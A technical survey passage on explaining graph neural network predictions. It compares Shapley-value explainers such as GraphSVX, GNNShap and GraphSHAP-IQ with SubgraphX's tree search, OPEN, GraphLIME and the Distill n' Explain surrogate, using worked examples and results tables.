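A Shapley value depends on what "absent" means, and a GNN has no input that represents a missing node, so an explainer must choose a replacement. *TN-SHAP-G* (Heidari and Rabusseau, 2026) treats this choice as a modelling decision that defines the game. Two explainers that use different replacements can therefore both compute exact Shapley values for the same prediction and still disagree.

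When GraphSVX isolates a node, it stops the node's messages but also lowers its neighbours' degrees. In the path 1–2–3, isolating node 3 lowers node 2's degree, so the weight of node 1's message to node 2 in a GCN layer rises from 0.41 to 0.50. Part of node 3's Shapley value therefore comes from the change in node 1's weight.

The main alternative is to keep the edges and replace the node's features with a mean. Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues (2025), in *Exact Computation of Any-Order Shapley Interactions for Graph Neural Networks*, use the mean over the graph. They prefer this to cutting out a subgraph because GNNs learn from particular kinds of graphs, such as molecules, and perform poorly on isolated pieces. But mean features can also cause distribution shift, because they can be unrealistic. If the features record each atom's element, an absent atom in benzene, which has six carbons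 and six hydrogens, becomes half carbon and half hydrogen.

Replacing features with their mean changes nothing on the synthetic datasets with constant features, so every Shapley value would be 0. Isolating nodes still works there because it changes the graph's structure. For a real application, it seems sensible to compute the scores with both replacements and to distrust any node's score that depends on the choice.

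### From coalitions to scores

GraphSVX fits a linear model to the queries, with one coefficient per player:

$$\min_{\phi}\sum_{S}\pi(S)\Big(\phi_0+\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i-v(S)\Big)^2,\qquad \pi(S)=\frac{m-1}{m\,|S|}\binom{m-1}{|S|}^{-1}$$

Here $m$ is the number of players and $\pi$ is the kernel weight. The empty and full coalitions get infinite weight, which enforces the efficiency axiom. Of the rest, very small and very large coalitions get the most weight, because individual effects are easiest to detect there. With ten players, a coalition of one gets 70 times the weight of a coalition of five.

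Duval and Malliaros prove that the coefficients are the Shapley values if the regression includes all $2^m$ coalitions. They also assume that the model is linear and the features are independent, so that the output with absent features set to their means equals the average output over those features' possible values. A GNN with ReLU layers isn't linear, so in practice GraphSVX estimates the Shapley values of a game in which absent features take their means.

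In both examples, the regression gives 0.40, 0.40 and 0, with a constant of 0.10. It predicts a probability of 0.50 when only A is present, but the either-part model returns 0.85 and the both-parts model returns 0.10. If all eight coalitions count equally, the fit explains 45% of the variance in the either-part example and 33% in the both-parts example. A fit this poor is a sign that the parts interact, and measuring it requires no access to the model beyond the queries. Duval and Malliaros report that the fit explains more than 90% of the variance on all their tasks, but their samples contain mostly very small and very large coalitions.

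To save queries, GraphSVX first drops nodes too far away to affect the target, and features whose values are close to the mean. It then samples features and nodes separately. The feature coalitions contain no nodes besides the target, and the node coalitions contain all the features. With ten features and ten nodes, this reduces the number of possible coalitions from 1,048,576 to 2,048. About 90% of the queries go to the smallest and largest coalitions, starting with single players and their complements, and the rest go to random ones.

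However, separate sampling can change the values, because it always adds the features before the nodes, whereas the Shapley value averages over both orders. Suppose that in the both-parts example A is a feature of the target and B is a neighbour. A has no effect without B, so A gets 0 and B gets all 0.80. In the either-part example, A gets 0.75 and B gets 0.05. Duval and Malliaros found that separate sampling gave identical explanations in their experiments, which suggests that features and neighbours interacted little there.

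### Tests with known motifs and with noise

Duval and Malliaros tested GraphSVX on four synthetic node-classification datasets, one synthetic graph-classification dataset and 4,337 real molecules, using a GNN with three convolutional layers. Accuracy measured how much of the known motif each explainer recovered. GraphSVX beat GNNExplainer, PGExplainer and PGM-Explainer on five of the six tasks. The exception appears to be the molecules, where the ground truth favours methods that score edges.

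The comparison of ways to choose coalitions is more revealing:

| Coalitions queried | Houses | Houses in two communities | Cycles | Grids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphSVX's sample | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Random sample of the same size | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Nearly all coalitions | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.77 |

GraphSVX's small sample of coalitions gave higher accuracy on every dataset than querying nearly all of them, which should bring the scores closest to the true Shapley values. On the cycles, accuracy rose from 0.83 with 500 samples to 0.95 with 1,500, then fell to 0.88 with 3,000. The fairness axioms therefore can't explain GraphSVX's high accuracy. Its bias toward very small and very large coalitions seems to suit these motifs, and a user who takes more samples to get better Shapley values may get a worse match with the ground truth.

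A further test used Cora and PubMed, which have no ground-truth explanations. Duval and Malliaros added 20% more features, filled with random values that resembled the real ones, and retrained the GNN. They explained 50 predictions and counted the noisy features among the top-ranked ones. GraphSVX's top-ranked features included almost no noisy ones, and generally fewer than those of GNNExplainer, GraphLIME, SHAP and LIME. A variant that masks a feature throughout the target's neighbourhood made noisy features easier to spot. On the two-community dataset, it identified the important features with 100% accuracy, against 65% for the standard method.

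Duval and Malliaros repeated the test with 20% more nodes, attached at random. GraphSVX again included almost none of them in its explanations, though GNNExplainer did nearly as well. Both tests assume that the retrained GNN ignores the noise. To check this for the nodes, the researchers looked at a graph attention network, which learns how much weight to give each neighbour. The average weight was 0.11 for noisy nodes and 0.15 for real ones. Because the weight for noisy nodes was far from zero, an explanation that included one might sometimes have been correct.

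### The cost of sampling

Exact Shapley values for $m$ players take $2^m$ queries, which is already about a million for 20 players. The simplest shortcut is to average a player's contribution over $K$ random coalitions, drawn with the probabilities in the Shapley formula. Heidari and Rabusseau give the variance of this estimate. For a model that always returns the same output for the same input, it is

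$$\mathrm{Var}[\hat\phi_i]=\frac{\mathrm{Var}[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)]}{K}$$

In the either-part example, A's contribution is 0.75 or 0.05 with equal probability, so its standard deviation is 0.35. Averaging 100 samples, at two queries each, gives an estimate with a standard error of 0.035. Halving that error takes four times as many queries. Small Shapley values are the hardest to estimate because the same absolute error is larger relative to the value.

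GraphSVX uses a regression, so this formula doesn't apply to it directly, but its sampling error can also be large. Heidari and Rabusseau compared its scores with exact Shapley values on molecules of up to 20 atoms from Mutagenicity, a dataset of mutagenic and harmless compounds. They measured cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of scores are proportional and negative when they point in opposing directions. The similarity averaged 0.45 with a standard deviation of 0.66, a spread so wide that some of the similarities must have been negative. They computed the exact values by replacing features with means, so if GraphSVX isolated the absent atoms, as it usually does, part of the gap would come from that difference in method.

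### GNNShap: edges as players

Akkas and Azad (2024), in *GNNShap*, kept the weighted regression but explained node predictions by scoring edges instead of nodes and features. GNNShap first discards edges that can't carry a message to the target within the GNN's number of layers, which on Cora removes 78 edges per target on average. It then samples coalitions of every size, whereas GraphSVX takes few of its samples from medium-sized ones. It skips coalitions in which the target has no incoming edges, since they all give the same output, and this saves about 20% of the predictions. It combines many perturbed graphs into one large graph, with no connections between them, so that a GPU can process them together.

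Akkas and Azad explained the first 100 test nodes in each of six datasets. They computed Fid− by removing the 30% of edges with the lowest scores, and Fid+ by removing the ten edges with the highest scores. They also ran GraphSVX's sampling scheme inside GNNShap's code.

| | Cora: Fid− | Cora: Fid+ | Cora: seconds | PubMed: Fid− | PubMed: Fid+ | PubMed: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGM-Explainer | 0.025 | 0.133 | 734 | 0.029 | 0.073 | 4,793 |
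| GraphSVX | 0.074 | 0.178 | 908 | 0.047 | 0.138 | 1,282 |
| GraphSVX's sampling in GNNShap | 0.062 | 0.200 | 24 | 0.093 | 0.131 | 26 |
| GNNShap, 10,000 samples | 0.009 | 0.206 | 7 | 0.011 | 0.136 | 5 |

Most of the speedup comes from the new code, since GraphSVX's sampling also runs quickly in it. The wider range of coalition sizes mainly improves Fid−, by identifying edges that can be removed without affecting the prediction. The comparison with the original GraphSVX is less fair, because the original had only 1,000 samples and Akkas and Azad had to convert its node scores into edge scores by averaging the scores of each edge's two endpoints.

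GNNShap needs no weights or gradients, only queries, the number of layers, and a model that accepts graphs with edges deleted. Its speed depends on running the model in large batches on a GPU, and an auditor with a slow web interface would still have to submit thousands of queries per explanation. Akkas and Azad acknowledge that their sampling gives no guarantee about the accuracy of the Shapley values. *Explainable AI for Jet Tagging* (2026) has since applied the method in particle physics, alongside GNNExplainer and Grad-CAM.

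### Exact interactions from the limited reach of message passing

Muschalik and colleagues avoid sampling error altogether for one common type of graph classifier. Their method, GraphSHAP-IQ, starts from Möbius interactions, which measure what a set of parts contributes beyond the contributions of all its smaller subsets:

$$m(S)=\sum_{T\subseteq S}(-1)^{|S|-|T|}\,v(T)$$

In the either-part example, A and B each contribute 0.75 alone, and their interaction contributes −0.70. In the both-parts example, A and B each contribute 0 alone, and their interaction contributes 0.80. The Shapley value divides each interaction equally among its members, so A gets 0.40 in both examples (0.75 − 0.70/2 in the first and 0.80/2 in the second).

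Most of these interactions are zero in a GNN with few layers, because nodes can interact in a node's embedding only if they all lie within $L$ steps of that node, where $L$ is the number of layers. This limit is exact here because absent nodes keep their edges, so no degrees change. A readout that adds or averages the embeddings and then applies a single linear layer creates no new interactions. GraphSHAP-IQ therefore queries only coalitions that fit inside some node's $L$-step neighbourhood. In a row of 30 nodes with a one-layer GNN, 116 of the more than a billion coalitions qualify. For a real 30-atom molecule, Muschalik and colleagues needed 7,693 queries.

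The results can show how atoms contribute jointly. For one mutagenic molecule, the interactions within its NO₂ groups contributed more than the nitrogen atoms alone. In a benzene molecule, the largest positive interaction was among all six ring carbons, which a list of single-atom scores could not show.

GraphSHAP-IQ uses only the model's outputs, but the user must know the number of layers and that the readout is linear. The outputs should be logits, because the softmax function creates interactions of its own. If a model returns only probabilities, the user can apply the method to the logarithm of the ratio between two classes' probabilities, which equals the difference between their logits. Dense graphs and deep GNNs still require a lot of computation, since each neighbourhood may cover most of the graph. When Muschalik and colleagues trained a GCN with a non-linear readout, they found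 interactions between atoms outside any shared neighbourhood, so the shortcut would no longer be exact.

Heidari and Rabusseau's TN-SHAP-G doesn't need this knowledge of the architecture. It fits a surrogate model with a small table of numbers for each node, linked along the graph's edges. It then calculates Shapley values and interactions from the surrogate without querying the original model again. If the surrogate is within $\varepsilon$ of the model on every coalition, each Shapley value is within $2\varepsilon$ of the model's. On small Mutagenicity molecules, about 50 queries were enough for a cosine similarity above 0.95, compared with 500 for sampling random orders.

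TN-SHAP-G saves queries, but not necessarily time. Fitting the surrogate took about 4 seconds per molecule in a low-budget setting and over three minutes in a more thorough one, while GraphSHAP-IQ took about 2 and 12 seconds for a complete explanation. TN-SHAP-G therefore makes most sense when each query takes a lot of time or money, or when the architecture is unknown. Heidari and Rabusseau also applied it to a graph transformer, in which distant nodes can interact directly, but they masked the nodes after the model's first embedding step, which requires access to more than the model's inputs and outputs.

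## SubgraphX: searching for one connected subgraph

SubgraphX, which Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2021) introduced in *On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations*, returns one connected piece of the graph. They argue that people find connected pieces easier to understand, and that small recurring patterns often determine how a network functions. Collecting the nodes with the highest Shapley values doesn't reliably produce a connected piece, because those nodes may lie far apart. In a molecule, they may be a carbon at one end and an oxygen at the other, when a chemist wants to know which chemical group the model responded to.

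In principle, an explainer could score every connected subgraph up to some size and return the best. A row of 30 nodes has only 465 connected subgraphs, but a star with one centre and 29 outer nodes has more than 536 million. The number generally grows exponentially with the size of the graph, as Bui, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) note in *Explaining Graph Neural Networks via Structure-aware Interaction Index*. SubgraphX therefore scores only some of the candidates, which it chooses by Monte Carlo tree search, a technique that Go-playing programs use to decide which moves to examine.

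### The search tree

The root of the tree is the whole graph, and each step down removes one node together with its edges. If the removal splits the remaining graph into separate pieces, SubgraphX keeps only the largest, so every subgraph in the tree is connected. A path ends at a leaf, where the subgraph is small enough to serve as an explanation. To limit the branching, Yuan and colleagues consider removing only 12 nodes at each step, usually those with the fewest edges.

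Each iteration follows one path from the root to a leaf. At subgraph $i$, the search chooses the removal

$$a^*=\arg\max_a\left[Q(i,a)+\lambda R(i,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b C(i,b)}}{1+C(i,a)}\right]$$

Here $R(i,a)$ is the score of the subgraph that remains after removal $a$, $C(i,a)$ is the number of times the search has already chosen that removal, and $Q(i,a)$ is the average score of the leaves it led to. The first term favours removals that led to high-scoring leaves (exploitation), while the second favours removals that leave a high-scoring subgraph but have been tried few times (exploration). The constant $\lambda$, which Yuan and colleagues set to 5 or 10, controls the balance between the two. At the end of a path, the search adds the leaf's score to the record of every removal along it.

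On the first visit to a subgraph, all the counts are zero, so the formula gives zero for every removal. The scores therefore have no effect on the first iteration, which takes whichever removal comes first in the list.

After 20 iterations, the published algorithm returns the leaf with the highest score. The code that Yuan and colleagues released in the DIG library instead returns the best subgraph within the user's size limit from all those it scored during the search.

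### Scoring a candidate

The score is a Shapley value in which the whole candidate subgraph $G_i$ counts as one player. The other players are the single nodes within $L$ steps of it, where $L$ is the number of layers. SubgraphX draws $T$ random coalitions $S_t$ of those nodes and averages the difference that the candidate makes:

$$\text{Score}(G_i)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[v(S_t\cup G_i)-v(S_t)\big]$$

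Absent nodes keep their edges, but their features become zero. This changes the input even on the synthetic datasets where every node has the same features, whereas substituting mean features would leave it unchanged. In a molecule, however, a row of zeros doesn't correspond to any element.

The limit of $L$ steps saves queries but is an approximation, because nodes up to $2L$ steps apart can interact in the embedding of a node between them. A non-linear readout can make even more distant nodes interact. The molecule and sentence classifiers that Yuan and colleagues explain use max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value of each embedding entry across the nodes, so a node's contribution depends on every other node in the graph.

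The user also has to know the number of layers, which DIG can count itself only by inspecting the model.

To explain a node's prediction, the search starts from that node's computation graph and should never remove the node itself. DIG's code appears to have a bug here. Python treats 0 as false, so if the node has index 0 in the computation graph, the code behaves as if there were no target node and may remove the node being explained.

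### A short search

Suppose that in the either-part example A, B and C are single nodes in a row, A–C–B, like two copies of a chemical group on one backbone. These are the exact scores of all the connected subgraphs:

| Subgraph | A, B, C | A, C | B, C | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |

Suppose $\lambda$ is 10, a leaf is a single node, and the size limit is two. From the root, removing A leaves {B, C} and removing B leaves {A, C}. Removing C leaves two pieces of equal size, and DIG keeps the first, say {A}.

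In the first iteration, the search takes the first option twice, going to {B, C} and then to {C}, a leaf with a score of 0. In the second iteration, {B, C} has one visit and an average of 0, so its value is 10 × 0.40 × √1 / 2 = 2. The other two options have no visits and a value of 4 each, so the search takes the first of them, {A, C}. From there it could go to {C}, which has a value of 0, or to {A}, which has a value of 4, so it ends at {A} with a score of 0.40.

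The search has now scored every subgraph in the table except the root, and four of them tie at 0.40. DIG breaks ties by choosing the smaller subgraph, then the one it found first, so it returns {A}. Nothing about the model favours A over B, and DIG would have returned {B} if the nodes had been numbered differently.

In practice, SubgraphX estimates the scores from samples, so chance determines which of the four tied subgraphs scores highest. Nearly half the time, it will be {A, C} or {B, C}, each of which includes a node that has no effect.

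### What a single subgraph leaves out

A chemist who sees only {A} cannot tell that B would have been an equally good explanation, so she may wrongly expect the prediction to change if she removes A.

The both-parts example gives the same table of scores, so SubgraphX again returns {A}, although A alone leaves the probability at 0.10. DIG also reports the model's output for the explanation alone and for the graph without it. Both outputs are 0.85 in the either-part example and 0.10 in the both-parts example, so a reader can tell the two models apart from these outputs but not from the scores. In the exactly-one model, every connected subgraph scores 0, so the scores can't guide the search.

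Requiring a connected subgraph causes another problem. The pair {A, B} has the best fidelity of any two parts in both examples, but SubgraphX can't return it here because A and B are connected only through C. If they were neighbours, the pair would have the highest score, 0.80.

A user can look for alternatives in the full list of scored subgraphs, which DIG also returns. Many near-ties will be the winner with a node added or removed, so it helps to look for ones that don't overlap with it. The user could also remove A and search again. In the either-part example, the model still gives 0.85 without A, and the second search would find B. Repeating this until the prediction changes would uncover each redundant part, but each repeat requires a full search.

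Bui and colleagues' method, MAGE, looks for several separate motifs, including ones that lower the probability of the predicted class. It estimates an interaction for every pair of nodes, then chooses connected groups of nodes that interact strongly with one another. On ten datasets, its explanations were up to 27.55% more accurate than those of the best of seven competing methods.

MAGE also changes the value being divided. Bui and colleagues object that the Shapley value ignores the graph's edges. *GStarX* (2022) makes the same objection and replaces the Shapley value with another value from game theory. When a coalition is disconnected, MAGE adds up the model's outputs for the separate pieces instead of running the model on all of them together. This avoids unnatural inputs, but it assumes that the pieces' contributions don't overlap. In the row A–C–B, A and B without C would count as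 0.85 + 0.85 = 1.70, although the model gives 0.90 for the two together. The measured interaction between A and B would shrink from −0.70 to −0.23, hiding most of their redundancy.

### Fidelity and run time

Yuan and colleagues tested SubgraphX on five datasets:

- MUTAG: 188 molecules, labelled by whether they cause mutations in a bacterium.
- BBBP: 2,039 molecules, labelled by whether they cross from the blood into the brain.
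- Graph-SST2: 70,042 sentences as graphs of words, labelled positive or negative.
- BA-2Motifs: 1,000 synthetic graphs, each containing a house or a five-node cycle.
- BA-Shape: one synthetic graph of 700 nodes with houses attached, for node classification.

They ran six experiments, using two types of GNN on MUTAG and one on each of the other datasets. At similar levels of sparsity, SubgraphX had the highest fidelity in five, while PGExplainer did slightly better on BA-Shape.

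Fidelity here means only Fid+, so these results don't show whether the chosen subgraphs are sufficient. The test may also favour SubgraphX, because it sets the features of removed nodes to zero, as SubgraphX does during its search. Yuan and colleagues had to convert the edge scores of GNNExplainer and PGExplainer into sets of nodes.

Some explanations help explain the GNN's errors. For example, the GNN classified a negative sentence as positive, and SubgraphX selected the phrase "truly going to inspire", which is positive on its own.

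For run times, Yuan and colleagues used 50 BBBP molecules with an average of about 25 atoms:

| Method | Time per molecule | Fid+ |
|---|---|---|
| Tree search with exact Shapley values | over 10 hours | – |
| Tree search, sampling from all nodes | 865.4 s | 0.53 |
| SubgraphX | 77.8 s | 0.55 |
| GNNExplainer | 16.2 s | 0.19 |
| PGExplainer | 0.02 s, after 362 s of training | 0.18 |

SubgraphX is 11 times faster than the version that samples from all nodes, probably mostly because it took 100 samples per score while that version took 1,000. Yuan and colleagues instead attribute the speedup to sampling only from nearby nodes.

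Removing the best-connected nodes first, rather than the least connected, cut the time per molecule from 107.2 seconds to 21.5, presumably because removing a central atom breaks off large pieces and shortens the search path. It also lowered fidelity from 0.66 to 0.61. The explanations in this comparison could contain up to 14 atoms, more than half of an average molecule.

### Queries per explanation

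The published settings imply many queries. Each sample needs two queries, so a score based on 100 samples takes 200. Scoring 12 possible removals at each step takes 2,400. Going from 25 atoms to five, DIG's default leaf size, takes 20 steps if each step removes one atom. That makes 48,000 queries per path, and 20 paths that share no steps would take 960,000.

The figure of 960,000 queries is an upper limit, because DIG reuses scores when paths meet and some removals cut off several atoms at once. But DIG considers 14 removals per step by default and runs a separate search for every class, which raises the limit to 2.24 million for a two-class model. DGL, another graph-learning library, uses 12 removals and 20 iterations but continues down to three nodes. A local GPU finishes the search in a minute or two, but sending 960,000 queries to a web interface at ten per second would take more than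 a day.

Mahlau, Berg and Kayser, in *[Re] On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations*, reimplemented SubgraphX and found that its most important settings are the number of iterations and the number of samples. Lowering either shortens the run time but reduces performance. They reproduced SubgraphX's advantage over GNNExplainer on MUTAG, but with a run time about seven times as long. They improved both fidelity and speed by starting the search greedily and scoring candidates by fidelity instead of the Shapley value.

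Verma, Deshmukh and Dasgupta (2026) also score candidates by fidelity in *Controllable GNN Explanations via Multi-Metric Preference Selection*. Their tree search lets the user give extra weight to familiar motifs and to explanations that stay similar when the graph changes slightly. With 20 iterations for each method, its explanations had higher fidelity than SubgraphX's on MUTAG at every explanation size, by more than the variation between runs. On PROTEINS, a dataset of protein graphs, the results only suggested an advantage. Some advantage is unsurprising because their method maximises the fidelity score used in the test.

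### OPEN: learning to sample subgraphs

SubgraphX starts from scratch for every prediction. A trained explainer such as PGExplainer avoids this, but it may fail on graphs unlike those it trained on. In *Towards Comprehensive and Prerequisite-Free Explainer for Graph Neural Networks* (IJCAI 2025), Zhang, Wang and colleagues present OPEN, an explainer meant to avoid this weakness. It is also meant to avoid two other problems they raise: most explainers need access to the model's internals, and some put learned weights on edges that already have features in the data, such as the size of a shareholding.

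OPEN first sorts the training graphs into artificial "environments" by clustering them, once by structure and once by node features. It then trains a generator that takes a graph and its environments and gives every node and edge a probability of belonging to the explanation. The generator samples subgraphs $G_c$, and OPEN runs the GNN on them. If the GNN predicts the same label as for the full graph, training makes that subgraph more probable, and otherwise less probable:

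$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_{G_c}\mathbf{1}[Y=\tilde Y]\log \text{Prob}(G_c)+\sum_{G_c}\mathbf{1}[Y\ne\tilde Y]\log\text{Prob}(G_c)$$

$Y$ is the GNN's label for the full graph and $\tilde Y$ is its label for the subgraph. This loss needs no gradients through the GNN, because it uses the label only to score each sample. Other terms compare prediction losses and limit the size of the explanation. OPEN also mixes in node embeddings from other environments, so that the generator trains on unfamiliar combinations.

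Zhang and colleagues say that OPEN works without access to the GNN's internals, but in their method the target GNN encodes the graph into the node embeddings that the generator uses. Unless the model returns those embeddings, OPEN is not strictly a black-box explainer. A separately trained encoder could perhaps supply the embeddings instead, though how much fidelity this would lose is unknown.

Sampling also does not fully solve the problem of equally good subgraphs, because $\text{Prob}(G_c)$ is a product of separate probabilities for the nodes and edges. If A and B each have a probability of 1/2, independent draws return A alone, B alone, both, or neither, each a quarter of the time.

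The tests used a graph attention network on versions of Cora and a synthetic dataset, Motif, in which the test graphs differ systematically from the training graphs. The table covers two of the Cora tests, one with a shift in node degrees and one with a shift in words. It uses the label version of fidelity, and "edges" means the edge density of the explanations.

| | Degrees: Fid+ | Degrees: Fid− | Degrees: edges | Words: Fid+ | Words: Fid− | Words: edges |
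|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGExplainer | 0.26 | 0.50 | 24% | 0.20 | 0.59 | 20% |
| GMT-SAM | 0.06 | 0.57 | 5% | 0.06 | 0.70 | 4% |
| OPEN | 0.57 | 0.33 | 21% | 0.69 | 0.27 | 36% |
| PGM-Explainer | 0.59 | 0.23 | 29% | 0.70 | 0.41 | 13% |
| GNNExplainer | 0.60 | 0.14 | 23% | 0.74 | 0.12 | 18% |

SubgraphX was not among the methods compared with OPEN. OPEN clearly beats PGExplainer and GMT-SAM, the only trained rival that Zhang and colleagues consider usable without internal access, but GMT-SAM's explanations were much smaller. In the word test, OPEN had a better Fid− than PGM-Explainer, but its explanations had almost three times the edge density. GNNExplainer, which fits each prediction separately, did better than OPEN on both fidelity scores in both tests.

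On Motif, OPEN's Fid− was 0.193 when the base graphs changed, far worse than GMT-SAM's 0.003. When the graphs' size changed, OPEN had a better Fid− than GMT-SAM, 0.112 against 0.215, but its Fid+ was only 0.012. Its explanations usually preserved the label, but removing them almost never changed it. In the either-part example, A alone behaves this way, but the GNN might also default to one class when it receives a damaged graph.

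Clustering seems to help even without a shift. On ordinary Motif test graphs, training with a single environment worsened Fid− from 0.234 to 0.650, although Fid+ improved from 0.035 to 0.143.

Once trained, OPEN took 7 seconds per 100 explanations in the degree test and 28 in the word test, compared with 48 and 49 for PGExplainer. Zhang and colleagues describe this as an average speedup of 63.78 times, but their timings show a 63.78% reduction in time. They acknowledge that OPEN can't handle shifts at several levels at once and that they can't verify whether it has captured the GNN's complete decision logic.

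## Distill n' Explain: copying the model with a linear one

SubgraphX may need hundreds of thousands of queries to explain one prediction. Distill n' Explain (DnX), Pereira and colleagues' method, can explain the predictions for every node in a graph after a single query. It trains a simple linear model to copy the GNN's outputs, then explains that model's predictions.

The copy is a surrogate model. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) gives a general formula for fitting one:

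$$\min_{g\in\mathcal{G}}\; L(g,h)+\lambda R(g)$$

$h$ is the original model and $\mathcal{G}$ is a family of interpretable models. $L$ measures how much the copy $g$ differs from $h$, $R$ penalises complexity, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them.

PGM-Explainer and GraphSVX also fit surrogates, but they fit a new local one for each prediction, so each surrogate only has to match the GNN near one input. DnX fits one global surrogate, which has to match the GNN on all inputs, but each further explanation then takes little computation.

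Some surrogates are themselves complex. RelEx, which Kakkad and colleagues list among the surrogate methods, trains a second GNN and then needs another explainer to interpret it. *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* considers this unnecessary, since perturbation methods can explain the original GNN directly. But the second GNN is useful to an outsider because she has its weights and can apply gradient methods to it.

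### GraphLIME: features from one neighbourhood

*GraphLIME* (Huang, Yamada and colleagues, 2020) fits a local surrogate without perturbing the graph. It collects the nodes within a few steps of the target and records their features and the GNN's predictions for them. It then looks for features in which nodes with similar values also have similar predictions:

$$\min_{\beta\ge 0}\;\frac{1}{2}\Big\|\bar L-\sum_{k=1}^{d}\beta_k\bar K^{(k)}\Big\|_F^2+\rho\|\beta\|_1$$

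The matrix $\bar K^{(k)}$ measures how similar each pair of nodes is in feature $k$, and $\bar L$ measures how similar their predictions are. Both matrices are centred and scaled. The penalty $\rho$ pushes most of the weights $\beta_k$ to zero, and the features with the largest weights are the explanation. The method favours features that are closely related to the predictions but not to one another. It can also detect non-linear relationships, such as a probability that is highest for intermediate values of a feature.

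GraphLIME returns only features, so it can't score nodes, and Huang and colleagues leave graph structure to future work. The method also needs a feature to vary between neighbours. If every paper in a neighbourhood contains the same word, the centred matrix for that word is all zeros, so GraphLIME can't select the word even if the GNN relies on it.

Huang and colleagues added ten random features to every node in Cora and Pubmed and retrained the GNN. In 200 explanations, GraphLIME and GNNExplainer selected almost none of the random features. LIME, which fits a linear model and ignores the graph, usually selected between one and four.

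In another test, they marked 30% of the features as untrustworthy and used the explanations to identify predictions that would change without those features. With ten features per explanation on Cora, GraphLIME had an F1 score of 95.3%, against 89.3% for LIME and 77.6% for GNNExplainer. However, the rule for GNNExplainer was stricter. A single untrustworthy feature in its explanation counted as a warning, while for GraphLIME and LIME a warning counted only if removing such features changed a linear model's prediction. Ten features chosen at random would include an untrustworthy one about 97% of the time, so the stricter rule probably caused many false alarms.

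### Training the copy

DnX's surrogate is a simple graph convolution (SGC), which is a GCN without the non-linear functions between its layers. The layers' weights then merge into a single matrix $\Theta$:

$$\hat Y=\text{softmax}(\tilde A^{L}X\Theta)$$

Here $\tilde A$ stands for the whole normalised matrix $\tilde D^{-1/2}(A+I)\tilde D^{-1/2}$ from the GCN formula. As in a GCN, each multiplication by $\tilde A$ carries information one edge further.

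Training adjusts $\Theta$ to minimise the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the class probabilities of the GNN, $\Phi$, and those of the copy, $\Psi$:

$$\min_\Theta\;\sum_{i\in V}\sum_c \hat Y^{(\Phi)}_{ic}\log\frac{\hat Y^{(\Phi)}_{ic}}{\hat Y^{(\Psi)}_{ic}}$$

The divergence is zero if the two models give the same probabilities for every node. The gradients pass only through the copy, so DnX is a black-box explainer in the strict sense. The user can choose $L$ without knowing the GNN's architecture. In Pereira and colleagues' experiments, however, the GNN and the copy both had three layers, and a user who doesn't know the architecture might choose an $L$ that doesn't match the GNN's depth.

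One query on the original graph provides all the training data for the linear model, because it returns a prediction for every node. DnX would therefore suit an auditor who has the graph and its features but can't delete edges. However, she would never observe how the GNN's predictions change when the graph changes.

### Reading the explanation off the copy

Because the copy is linear up to the softmax, its logits for node $i$ are a sum with one term for each node, plus a bias $b$:

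$$Z_i=\sum_j \tilde A^{L}_{ij}X_j\Theta+b$$

FastDnX, the faster of the two versions, turns these terms into scores:

$$\mathcal{E}_j=\tilde A^{L}_{ij}X_j\Theta\,(Z_i-b)^{\top}$$

With several classes, each term has one number per class. The score measures how strongly node $j$ pushes the logits in the direction of their total.

Take the row of nodes 1–2–3 again, with $L=1$, a single logit and no bias. Suppose $X\Theta$ is 2, 1 and −1 for the three nodes, and FastDnX explains the prediction for node 2.

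| Node | Weight in $\tilde A$ | $X\Theta$ | Term | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.408 | 2 | 0.816 | 0.605 |
| 2 | 0.333 | 1 | 0.333 | 0.247 |
| 3 | 0.408 | −1 | −0.408 | −0.303 |

Before rounding, the terms add up to a logit of 0.742, and each score is a term multiplied by that logit. Node 1 contributes most, and node 3 counts against the prediction. Setting a node's features to zero changes the copy's logit by that node's term, whichever other nodes are present. The terms are therefore exact Shapley values for the copy's logit, and computing them requires no sampling.

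The original DnX solves an optimisation problem instead. It looks for node weights that preserve the copy's logits as closely as possible:

$$\min_{\mathcal{E}\in\Delta}\left\|\tilde A_i^{L}\,\text{diag}(\mathcal{E})X\Theta-\tilde A_i^{L}X\Theta\right\|_2^2$$

$\Delta$ is the set of non-negative weights that add up to 1. Without this constraint, the solution would give every node a weight of 1, which wouldn't show which nodes matter more.

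Pereira and colleagues prove that the problem is convex, so the search can't get stuck at a poor local optimum. But the proof doesn't rule out several equally good solutions. In the example, weights of 0.845, 0.155 and 0 reproduce the logit exactly, and so do weights of 0.939, 0 and 0.061. The first solution ranks node 2 above node 3. The second ranks node 3 above node 2 and gives a positive weight to a node that lowers the logit. FastDnX avoids both problems because its scores follow directly from the copy and can be negative.

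### What a linear copy makes of the small examples

The either-part, both-parts and exactly-one models all return 0.90 for the full graph, so that output can't tell DnX which model it is copying. (The exactly-one model returns 0.10 when exactly one of A and B is missing, and 0.90 when both or neither are.) It has to learn the difference from other nodes. Suppose a large graph contains equal numbers of nodes with neither part nearby, with only A, with only B and with both, and that the copy can give each part its own weight. Minimising the KL divergence then gives these probabilities:

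| Parts nearby | Neither | A only | B only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either-part model | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Its copy | 0.18 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.98 |
| Both-parts model | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Its copy | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.81 |
| Exactly-one model | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Its copy | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The copies of the first two models are fairly good, and they differ as the models do. One part is enough for a high probability in the first copy but not in the second. The difference is mostly in the bias, which is −1.5 in the first copy and −4.4 in the second. A and B each have a weight of about 2.7 in the first and 2.9 in the second. FastDnX subtracts the bias before it scores the nodes, so it reports A and B as equally important in both cases. A user could recover the difference by running the copy with only A present.

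The copy fails to reproduce the exactly-one model and gives both parts a weight of zero. The user could at least notice this, because the copy's outputs would differ from the GNN's.

### How much the guarantee covers

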